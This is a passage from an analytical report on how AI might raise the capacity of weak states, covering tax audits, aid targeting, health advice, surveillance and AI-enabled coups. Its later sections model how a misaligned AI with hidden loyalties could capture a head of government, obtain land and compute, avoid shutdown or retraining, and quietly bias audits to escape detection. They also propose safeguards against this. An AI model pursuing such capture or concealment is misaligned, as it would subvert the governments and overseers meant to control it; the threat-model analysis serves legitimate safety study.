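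The contrast with property values is useful because both experiments involved the same country's tax administration. For the property tax, the government could pay assessors for 4,916 fairly reliable valuations and train the algorithm on them. Nobody can look up how much tax a firm has evaded, so the audit formula could not learn from true evasion, as Knebelmann and colleagues note. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled at their task, while the officials who valued houses were not. AI seems most likely to outperform officials on judgments that they make badly and that someone can check cheaply.

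### Catching firms that do not exist

Businesses can evade value-added tax (VAT) by buying receipts for supplies they never received. Suppose the rate is 10 percent and a shop sells goods for 1,000 rupees after buying supplies for 600. It owes 100 rupees on its sales minus the 60 it already paid on its supplies, or 40. If a fake company sells it a receipt for another 300 rupees of supplies, its bill falls to 10. The fake company never pays the tax on the invented sale and disappears when inspectors look for it.

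In *Who's Bogus?*, Mittal, Mahajan and Reich (2018) trained a model on VAT returns from Delhi to find these companies. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Tax officials had inspected only some firms, and a firm they had never caught might be honest or might be a fraud they had missed. The model therefore had to learn from data in which only the caught firms' status was certain.

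Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, then tested such a model in the field in an Indian state. Inspectors visited firms the model marked as suspicious, except for a random group that the researchers held back for comparison. The model accurately identified firms that did not exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations the tax department canceled or the amount of tax it recovered.

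Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons. One is the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. An inspector who finds an empty office has proved that the firm is not there, but someone else must still open a case, notify the owner and cancel the registration. The other is selection bias. A model trained on frauds officials have already caught may be best at finding the kind they would have caught anyway. The IGC adds that the training labels only roughly match the violations on which officials can legally act.

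If the law allowed it, an AI agent could open the case, send the notice and suspend the firm's registration the same day, before the firm sold more receipts. Recovering the lost tax would remain hard, because a company that exists only on paper has nothing to seize. The government would have to pursue the real firms that bought the receipts, and their owners may have lawyers and friends in office.

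### Sending money by phone

When the pandemic began, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on surveys to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use. The government's Novissi program scored mobile subscribers across the country and paid the poorest through their phones, without needing a census or an official in each village.

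The main measure of success is the exclusion error, the share of poor people whom the program misses. The model reduced this error by 4 to 21 percent compared with the government's other option, paying people in the poorest areas. If that option had missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the model would have missed 40 to 48. A complete social register would have done better than the model, but Togo did not have one and could not have built one in time. The gain in accuracy was modest, so speed was the stronger reason to use the model.

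The same idea had mixed results in Afghanistan and did badly in Bangladesh. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a cash program there for the poorest 21 percent of households. Researchers compared a model based on phone records with a conventional survey of what people owned. The model identified 32 percent of the poor households, and the survey identified 52 percent. Random selection would have identified 21 percent. Phone use in the area had little to do with poverty, and 6 percent of households could not be linked to any phone records.

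A government that copied Togo's method would therefore have to test it first, which takes a household survey and people who can interpret the results. It would also need mobile coverage and shops where people can turn the payment into cash. If people know that their phone use determines whether they get money, they may start to use their phones differently.

### Advice for staff with little training

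Language models could provide expertise to the nurses and teachers a weak state already employs. The World Bank says that charities and technology companies have invested heavily in this hope, but that the evidence from clinics in poorer countries is mixed. In a trial in Kenya, feedback from a model led clinicians to keep better records and follow guidelines more closely, but did not significantly improve patients' health. In Nigeria, a model did not reliably spot diagnoses that health workers had missed, and it recommended too many laboratory tests, as doctors in rich countries might. In Rwanda, researchers wanted a model to decide on referrals from recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

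The Nigerian health workers found the advice helpful but were not good at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a nurse working alone would treat 60 of 100 patients correctly, and the model's advice would be right for 80. If she follows it for half her patients, chosen roughly at random, she treats about 70 correctly. To treat more than 80 correctly, she would have to know when to overrule the model, which takes some of the training she lacks. The advice is also based only on what she writes down about the patient, so it can't account for a symptom she overlooks.

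These studies came out in 2025 and 2026 and tested older models than those now available. Newer models may give better advice, but the Rwandan recordings would be just as hard to hear. The evidence is also limited so far. Of 9,762 studies of AI in health care that the World Bank counted, 17 measured its causal effect on health, quality or efficiency in settings with few resources.

Scheduling looks like an easier task for a computer. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports on an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a large backlog and a legal deadline for each case. Managers had always assigned the cases. In the second half of 2023, a program assigned them for a randomly chosen group of analysts, using each case's difficulty and how long its steps should take. The data cover 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

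Analysts whose managers assigned their cases finished about 40 percent on time. When a program assigned the cases instead, that share fell by about 5 percentage points. The managers knew who wrote well and who worked reliably under pressure, and they gave hard cases to experienced people. The program lacked this information and spread the work evenly. The agency separately tested suggested completion dates, which raised the on-time share by about 4 points, mostly where managers still assigned the cases. Advice therefore worked better than replacing the managers. However, the program was a conventional optimizer that could not learn, and the agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts whose abilities it had no record of.

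The World Bank describes an algorithm that assigns more than 10,000 Kenyan court cases a year to over 1,500 mediators and has raised the chance of a successful mediation. It estimates each mediator's skill from the results, and court officers make the final decision.

### What governments have bought, and what they have announced

The World Development Report 2026 is the World Bank's first full assessment of AI in poorer countries. It advises most of these countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local languages and conditions, and to leave the most advanced models to others. The report examined how governments use AI by having a language model sort about 6.1 million public contracts. Of the AI systems identified, 88.7 percent served the government's internal work, such as forecasting and fraud detection. Older kinds of AI that predict or optimize made up 78.5 percent of the systems,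 and generative AI, which includes language models, made up 7.6 percent.

Contracts don't capture all government use of AI, because officials can use free chatbots on their phones without one. The figures are also a poor guide to the weakest states, because the sample contains over 12,000 AI contracts from high-income countries and fewer than 400 from low-income ones.

The World Bank also asked governments what holds back their use of AI. In poorer countries, they mostly blamed the skills and internet access of frontline staff and citizens for problems in serving the public, and the quality of their data for problems in their own offices. The World Bank sent the survey to 129 economies and 60 replied, but the main comparison includes only 12 low-income ones. Governments too disorganized to reply probably have more trouble with AI than these answers suggest. Those that did reply may also have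 found it easier to blame poor data than a minister who did not want the system to work.

Tax offices are ahead of most other agencies in using AI. According to the World Bank, 62 percent of them worldwide used it by 2023. South Africa's tax office issued 5.8 million automatic assessments in 2025 and paid more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. In Singapore, an AI agent lets taxpayers check what they owe, change a payment plan and pay. The agent saved taxpayers an estimated 11,666 hours in 2024, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Both countries could do this because they already had digital records of what people earned and owed.

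In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would handle public procurement and free it of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens get documents from the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. Even if it does, people will still write the specifications beforehand and inspect the finished work afterward, and a corrupt official can cheat at either stage.

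Handing decisions to software also spreads mistakes faster. The World Bank reports that an automated system in the Netherlands wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud between 2015 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the scandal, and the government resigned. In a country with weak courts and a frightened press, the same error might have continued much longer, and officials might have counted the withheld benefits as savings.

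### How fast capacity might rise

AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The forecast depends on governments quickly closing gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of their institutions. This is a demanding condition, because those gaps make up much of what separates a weak state from a strong one.

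The argument for a sharp rise is still serious. Training enough doctors, agronomists and auditors takes generations, whereas a government can copy software in an afternoon. AI is also reaching poorer countries sooner than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. And central offices can use AI without connecting every village. A meteorological service can run a trained forecasting model on a laptop. One study in the Indian state of Telangana found that giving farmers monsoon forecasts brought more than half the benefit of a large irrigation scheme.

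AI agents strengthen this argument because they could do whole jobs. Suppose staff time is all that limits an office, and AI takes over a share *a* of the work. The same staff can then handle

1/(1 − a)

times as many cases. School principals in Africa, Asia and Latin America spend 30 to 35 percent of their time on administration and budgets. If AI did all of it, they would have about 1.5 times as much time for everything else (1/0.65). In a tax office where AI did 90 percent of the work, the staff could handle ten times as many returns, and at 95 percent, twenty times as many. Capacity might therefore rise slowly for years and then very steeply in offices where agents come to do nearly everything. Trials of earlier tools would give little warning of this, since most of them left the bulk of the work to people.

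The formula stops working once something other than staff time limits the office. Twenty times as many tax bills will not bring in twenty times as much money if the courts can hear only a few cases a week. Somebody also has to check the agent's work, which takes time.

The World Bank's own growth forecasts are much more modest than its headline. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year during the 2020s. After ten years, their economies would be about 8 percent larger than otherwise, a size they would have reached about two years later without the faster growth. In advanced economies, potential growth rises from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year. State capacity may improve faster or slower than national income, but the forecast doesn't show a century's progress in a decade. It also suggests that the gap between rich and poor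 countries could widen.

AI tools depend on electricity and often on internet access, but nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable power, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet connection. Many government records also exist only on paper or in the memory of staff. AI can help turn paper records into data. In Brazil, a system that reads scanned court files cut one step in screening Supreme Court appeals from 40 minutes to 5 seconds. But AI cannot supply records that were never made, such as birth certificates that were never issued.

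Even when a ministry uses AI to make up for missing skills, it needs people who can judge a seller's claims, connect the tool to its files and notice when it goes wrong. Without them, it depends on the seller. The World Bank warns that AI companies now charge less than their costs to win customers and draw governments in with free pilots. Once a ministry's data and routines are inside one company's system, leaving is expensive. A foreign supplier can also raise its prices, go bankrupt or stop the service on its own government's orders. But dependence also has advantages. In 2022 Ukraine moved more than 100 state registers to foreign cloud companies, and the registers kept working while the war destroyed buildings at home.

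Politics may matter most. Rulers who weaken their own agencies out of fear, as Migdal described, would have reasons both to welcome AI and to refuse it. They might welcome it because software cannot build a following in the districts or plot with the army. A president who could watch his tax chief's every decision might also have less reason to keep the tax office weak. But anyone who runs a system that records what everyone earns, or who can switch it off, is powerful too. Lower-level officials who live on bribes will resist an AI agent that takes over their work, as local officials in Andhra Pradesh resisted the smartcards.

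A sharp rise in state capacity seems most plausible for paperwork in countries, mostly middle-income ones, that already have digital records and a government that wants results. The weakest states could gain a few very capable central offices, much as Angola had a capable oil company, while their schools and rural clinics improve slowly. I expect capacity in these states to grow slowly overall unless AI also becomes cheap and reliable at physical work, which would remove some limits that software can't.

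### Watching a crowd

Artificial intelligence may improve coercion sooner than public services, because a ruler who wants to stop a protest does not have to reach the whole country. Suppose 10,000 people march in the capital and the police can arrest 200 of them. Without facial recognition, the police arrest whoever they can catch, but with it they can identify the 200 organizers and arrest them at home over the following days. The number of arrests is the same, but the movement loses its leaders, and the other marchers learn that the police can find them too.

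The best evidence that this works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with reports of unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. Protests might have faded afterward anyway, so the economists tested the technology's effect using the weather, because more people protest when it is good. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

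China already had what such cameras need, including photographs of citizens linked to their names and a large police force to pursue the people identified. A weak state may have neither. The World Bank notes that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance after unrest at home, but buying a system doesn't show that it works. Some systems evidently do work, at least in cities. Uganda's police bought a camera network from China's Huawei and acknowledged using it to find suspects after the deadly protests of November 2020. Facial recognition would help much less against rebels in the countryside, where there are few cameras and the police cannot safely go.

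### Rulers who need fewer people

Even with excellent surveillance cameras, a ruler still needs people to make arrests, and they may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems and robots can do their work and obey one person, that person no longer has to persuade anyone to cooperate.

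An illegal order that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail. Suppose an order needs 1,000 people, each with a 1 percent chance of exposing or sabotaging it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the order needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent. Real people do not decide independently, since soldiers tend to obey or desert when their comrades do, but the general point still holds.

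Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the state then relies on. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military networks. Davidson and colleagues propose auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, limiting any one person's control over them, and setting rules that forbid AI from helping with coups.

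Their argument is a forecast about AI and robots that could replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, and it applies first to the countries and companies that build the most advanced systems. A weak state would have to import these systems. Drones and robots need spare parts, power and technicians, as well as software updates from abroad. An imported system could free a president from depending on his own officers but make him dependent on the supplier, much as Touadéra came to depend on Wagner. If the supplier had built in a hidden loyalty, a government with few engineers would be unlikely to find it.

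## What capturing a leader would yield as capacity rises

An AI system with a hidden loyalty could pursue its aims through the president it advises or through the offices it runs. Capturing the president would help the AI even where the offices barely function, because foreign companies and governments act on her signature alone. How much more this would help in a stronger state depends on what the AI wants her to order.

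### A formula for the gain

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, not a finding from the literature, and its numbers are invented:

expected gain = p × (S + k × I)

Here p is the chance that the AI captures the leader. S is the value to the AI of acts that need only a signature, such as a mining concession or a vote in an international body. I is the value of orders that depend on officials, if officials carried out every one in full, and k is the share of that value the state can deliver. The part in brackets is the value of the office.

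Suppose S is 2 and I is 10. If the state carries out a fifth of what its leader orders (k = 0.2), the office is worth 4 (2 + 0.2 × 10). Better administration that raises k to 0.6 doubles the office's value to 8. In a country with valuable minerals and a good harbor, S might be 8. The same improvement then raises the office's value from 10 to 14, only 40 percent, because most of the original value didn't depend on the administration.

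| State | S | I | k | Value of the office | p | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, little to sign away | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| The same, with more capacity | 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Weak, much to sign away | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| The same, with more capacity | 8 | 10 | 0.6 | 14 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Strong | 20 | 200 | 0.8 | 180 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

The strong state is the better target in this table, even though its leader is ten times as hard to capture. After the rise in capacity, the first weak state would match the strong state only if the weak state's leader were 22.5 times as easy to capture (180/8).

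S and I should include only what the leader would not have done anyway. If a president already sells concessions to whoever pays, an AI with money, or with a human partner who has some, could buy one without influencing her.

### Whether unchecked leaders are easier to capture

The tenfold difference in p is a guess. None of the studies cited here describes an AI capturing a head of government, so they provide no cases for estimating p in either kind of state.

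Leaders of weak states may be easier to mislead through an AI adviser. In a strong state, a briefing paper usually passes through several departments before it reaches the leader, and someone may notice a false claim. A president with few able staff may read her AI adviser's drafts without anyone else having checked them. But rulers who move their officials around to stop them building a following may be just as suspicious of foreign software. Leaders of strong states may also use AI for more of their work, since more of their governments' records are digital.

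A parliament or court with a veto doesn't make the leader herself harder to persuade. It limits what she can do afterward. The formula can allow for this with one more term:

expected gain = p × v × (S + k × I)

where v is the share of the AI's preferred orders that gets past everyone who could block them. The table assumes that v is 1 everywhere, which is unfair to strong democracies. If the strong state's institutions block half of these orders, its office is worth 90 and the expected gain is 0.9, barely more than the 0.8 from the first weak state with more capacity. If they block three-quarters, the gain is 0.45 and the weak state is the better target.

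Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths affected economic growth most where leaders faced the fewest constraints, which supports including v. Control of an unchecked office therefore seems to be worth more, but the study provides no evidence on whether an AI could gain that control.

Vetoes also protect less when the people who hold them rely on the same adviser. Suppose three ministers must all approve a decree, and an AI has a one-in-ten chance of winning over each. If their advice comes from unrelated sources, the chance of winning over all three is one in a thousand. If all three use the same system, with the same hidden aim in each office, the chance could be closer to one in ten.

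*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. It warns that many companies could fail together if one of these services fails. Governments that buy from the same few suppliers would run a similar risk.

This also changes the comparison between weak and strong states, because a weak state that is a poor target on its own may be part of an attractive group. Suppose the leaders of 20 states like the first one, each with k at 0.6, take advice from one AI system. Their offices are worth 160 together, nearly as much as the strong state's, and the expected gain is 16. If either all the leaders are captured or none are, the chance of capturing all 20 is one in ten. Capturing them would also bring 20 votes in the United Nations General Assembly,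 compared with one for a strong state.

### Strong states would gain capacity too

AI could raise k in the strong state as well. The possible increase is smaller there because k can't exceed 1, but even a small increase applies to a much larger base. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.85 would add 10 to the value of the strong state's office, which is more than the first weak state's office is worth even with k at 0.6.

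Strong states also start with digital records, reliable power and engineers who can connect an AI agent to a tax database, so their lead over weak states may grow.

The value of I may grow too. A government whose software can read every invoice in the country can give orders that would be pointless today. This would probably happen first in countries where businesses already send their invoices to the tax office.

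For these reasons, a rise in k is a poor reason to expect weak states to become the main targets. It makes a weak state's office more valuable than before, perhaps several times more, but not more valuable than a strong state's. The trials in India, Ghana and Senegal can't show which kind of state will improve faster, because each tested a tool in only one country.

### What a weak state could offer

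A misaligned AI might want land, electricity, computers to run on, and protection from anyone trying to shut it down. A weak state's leader can provide some of this by signing documents. She can lease a site, license a company that acts for the AI, issue passports to the people who run it, and refuse requests from foreign police. The Central African Republic's government has offered land and passports to foreigners for cryptocurrency, so it's plausible that a poor government would sell such things.

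Computing power is harder to provide. The leader can sign the lease, but somebody has to bring in the chips, the cooling equipment and the technicians. Most people in the Central African Republic have no electricity, so the site would also need its own power plant. A foreign company could supply all of this, but like a mining company it would risk losing the site to rebels or the next government. A weak state with a large dam or gas field and a secure coast would be a better location than one at war.

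These assets mostly belong to S. If the AI wants them, a more capable tax office or school system hardly affects the value of capturing the leader, though better police might make the site safer. Capacity matters much more to an AI that wants to control a population, for example by finding and arresting the people who oppose it.

Capturing the leader of a weak state would be almost useless for some aims. Most advanced chips, and most of the companies that develop the leading AI systems, are in a few rich countries and China. An AI trying to stop its developer from retraining it would gain little from capturing the president of a country with no AI developers, unless it could first copy itself to a computer there.

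This reasoning is based on what weak states have sold to people. It is not evidence about what an AI would seek or how much power and computing any particular government could supply.

### Controlling the offices instead of the leader

An AI that assesses taxes, drafts orders and directs the police might not need the leader. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their governments in this way without a coup and without any AI planning it.

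One argument is that states serve people partly because of elections and partly because they depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI does this work, a ruler can neglect people he no longer needs. Elections may continue and politicians may still formally make the decisions, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, write the text and explain what existing law means.

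Governments would have ordinary reasons to let AI replace human officials. AI administration may be cheaper and faster, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument rather than data. Their closest thing to evidence is a comparison with states funded by oil, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say. But oil states still need soldiers and clerks, so the comparison covers only one of the ways governments depend on people. Many weak states already depend little on their citizens' taxes, so in those states AI would mainly end the ruler's dependence on officials and soldiers.

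The formula can show when the offices would be a better target than the leader. If *a* is the share of delivered orders that AI agents carry out, then controlling those agents is worth

a × k × I

With *a* at 0.9, the agents are worth 144 of the office's 180 in the strong state. They are worth only 1.8 of 10 in the weak state with much to sign away, where *k* is 0.2 and *a* is the same. Software that runs the tax office can't sell a mine, because the buyer wants the signature of a recognized government. The leader therefore remains the main target in the weakest states, and the offices become more attractive targets as AI takes over the work and capacity rises.

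Control of the agents is also less secure than the formula suggests, since a leader who notices it can switch them off. An AI that openly ignored her orders might lose its position in a day, but one that chose which 100 of 10,000 firms to audit could favor its allies for years, because nobody knows what the right choice would have been.

In Albania, people rather than an AI allegedly misused their control of an agency that runs government systems. The National Agency for the Information Society developed and operates Diella, the country's AI "minister". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026, none of the accused had been indicted,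 and the tenders did not include Diella's development.

A legal expert at King's College London asked whether the makers of Diella, Albania's AI minister, could have set it to pass dubious contracts or give the government false information, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026), a Russian-language report relaying The New York Times. There is no sign that they did. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that nothing so far links the platform itself to wrongdoing, and that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear almost a year after its appointment. The government also never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. If Diella did take over tenders, anyone who could alter its settings could influence every contract without having to persuade the prime minister.

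### The official who prepares the papers

An AI that controls a leader's paperwork may end up controlling the leader. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the right to decide from the ability to process the information that decisions depend on. China's emperors always had the right to decide, but they could not read every report from a vast country, so much of the processing passed to the people who handled their documents.

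Tang emperors bypassed the slow civil service by sending urgent military orders through palace eunuchs. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. The emperor still made the decisions, but the eunuchs influenced which problems he thought were urgent.

Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was, and some of them agreed with the chancellor. Zhao Gao later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted. He had learned which officials would contradict him, and the prosecutions deterred the others from doing so.

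Niu thinks AI systems that search files, rank them and draft replies could acquire similar power. A busy leader can approve a polished draft in a minute but might need a day to reconstruct the evidence behind it. She can still refuse, but she seldom has a reason to, because the system that wrote the draft also chose what she read.

If this is right, p and k are connected, because the AI agents that raise a state's capacity also handle more of what reaches the leader, which makes her easier to influence. Suppose the same agents raise k from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first weak state and p from 0.10 to 0.20. The expected gain then quadruples, from 0.4 to 1.6, although the value of the office only doubles.

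Niu also compares Zhao Gao's test with training language models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with the user. This comparison is less convincing because a flattering adviser follows a president's views instead of replacing them, even if it leaves her badly informed. A misaligned AI would need to change her mind or withhold facts that might have changed it.

### How long capture would last

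The value of a captured leader also depends on how long she stays captured and in office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody corrects it. In a weak state, correction may come from outside, as when international lenders and the regional monetary union pressed the Central African Republic to drop bitcoin as legal tender. A coup or an election could also remove the captured leader, and the AI would then have to capture her successor.

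Suppose the first weak state's office yields 4 a year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone discovers the capture and ends it. Capture then lasts ten years on average and yields 40 in total. If higher capacity doubles the yearly yield to 8 but doubles the chance of discovery to 20 percent, capture lasts five years on average and still yields 40. If the chance of discovery is above 20 percent, the rise in capacity makes the leader a worse target.

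A capable state has auditors and computer specialists who might notice that an adviser's recommendations always favor the same company. But the people who could investigate may work for the captured leader, and AI may by then have replaced some of them. The only data in this report on whether digital administration affects how easily AI failures are seen come from Niu, and they weakly suggest that it makes failures harder to see.

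The study covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, listed at least one incident. Niu then compared this with the country's previous-year score on a United Nations index of online public services. The comparison uses changes within each country, so lasting differences between countries don't affect the results.

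| Outcome | Coefficient on online services | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any incident recorded (logit model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Rate of incidents | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

If the index runs from 0 to 1, as the UN publishes it, the first row means that a country whose score rose by 0.1 was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident the following year. With only ten countries, this estimate is very uncertain. The coefficient's 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −2.1 to +0.1, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

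The logit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, gives a result that is barely significant at the 5 percent level. It excludes four countries where the answer was the same every year, leaving six. Standard errors are unreliable with so few countries. The UN also publishes its index only every second year, so the yearly data contain less information than the number of observations suggests. The third row shows no relationship with the rate of incidents.

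Even a solid correlation would be hard to interpret. Governments with better online services may make fewer mistakes, which would also leave fewer incidents to report. Niu acknowledges this and calls the analysis a "plausibility probe". The database also includes failures by private companies, which have little to do with a ministry's website. And since the sample has no weak states, it can't show what would happen as one becomes stronger.

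Niu relies more on cases, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove they did not owe the money. The harm continued until its scale forced a public inquiry. This shows that a capable government can overlook a serious failure in its own software for a long time. But Australia, like the Netherlands in its own welfare scandal, had institutions that could eventually investigate.

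Some safeguards would make capture easier to detect. Niu proposes that an AI system should list the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each, force a pause before important approvals, and attach the case against its own recommendation. A weak state may lack staff who can read these lists and know enough to question them. It could hire foreign auditors, but they would see the president's papers, and she would depend on them as well.

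### Capacity that rises without checks

AI could also lower a weak state's capacity. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and neither dominates. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI matching or exceeding people at all kinds of decisions could push a country out of this corridor on either side. The state could use such AI to watch and control everyone, or private groups could become so capable with it that people no longer need or obey the state.

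The second danger seems especially relevant to a government that already shares its territory with rebels and smugglers. If those groups learned to use AI faster than officials did, k might fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The first weak state's office would then be worth 3 instead of 4, and a misaligned AI might gain more by helping a warlord.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the power of state and society in several countries over time. Iran after 1979 and China after 1949 leave the corridor because the state outgrows society, while the Democratic Republic of Congo ends low on both, at about 3.2 each. These scores are weak evidence because the models were probably trained on discussions of Acemoglu and Robinson's book and may repeat its conclusions. The paper's account of Congo also puts a peak under Mobutu before independence in 1960,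 although he seized power in 1965. Still, Iran and China are reasonable examples of a state becoming much stronger without its rulers becoming easier to restrain.

The worrying case, in Mann's terms, is when infrastructural power rises and despotic power stays high. An unchecked president whose orders seldom take effect outside the capital would then see them carried out across the country. With v at 1, raising k from 0.2 to 0.6 doubles the value of the first weak state's office from 4 to 8. If the country also gains courts and a parliament that block half of what a misaligned AI would want, the value stays at 4.

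The same technology could weaken existing checks. Officials who ignore orders make a state less effective, but they also stop some orders that nobody should carry out. A teacher who skips class and a policeman who won't fire on a crowd both lower the share of orders that take effect, and a president who replaced them with software would end both the absences and the refusals. Suppose such refusals now block half of what the AI would want, so that v is 0.5 and the office is worth 2. If AI agents replaced these officials, k could rise to 0.6 and v to 1, and the office would be worth 8.

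An unchecked ruler has little reason to prevent this. If he can find the money, he can buy an AI system for his tax office or his police within a year or two, whereas independent courts take much longer to build and would limit him personally. Foreign lenders and suppliers may have more influence at the time of purchase than later. They could insist on outside audits, or records of who changed the system's instructions, before the ruler and his officials come to depend on it.
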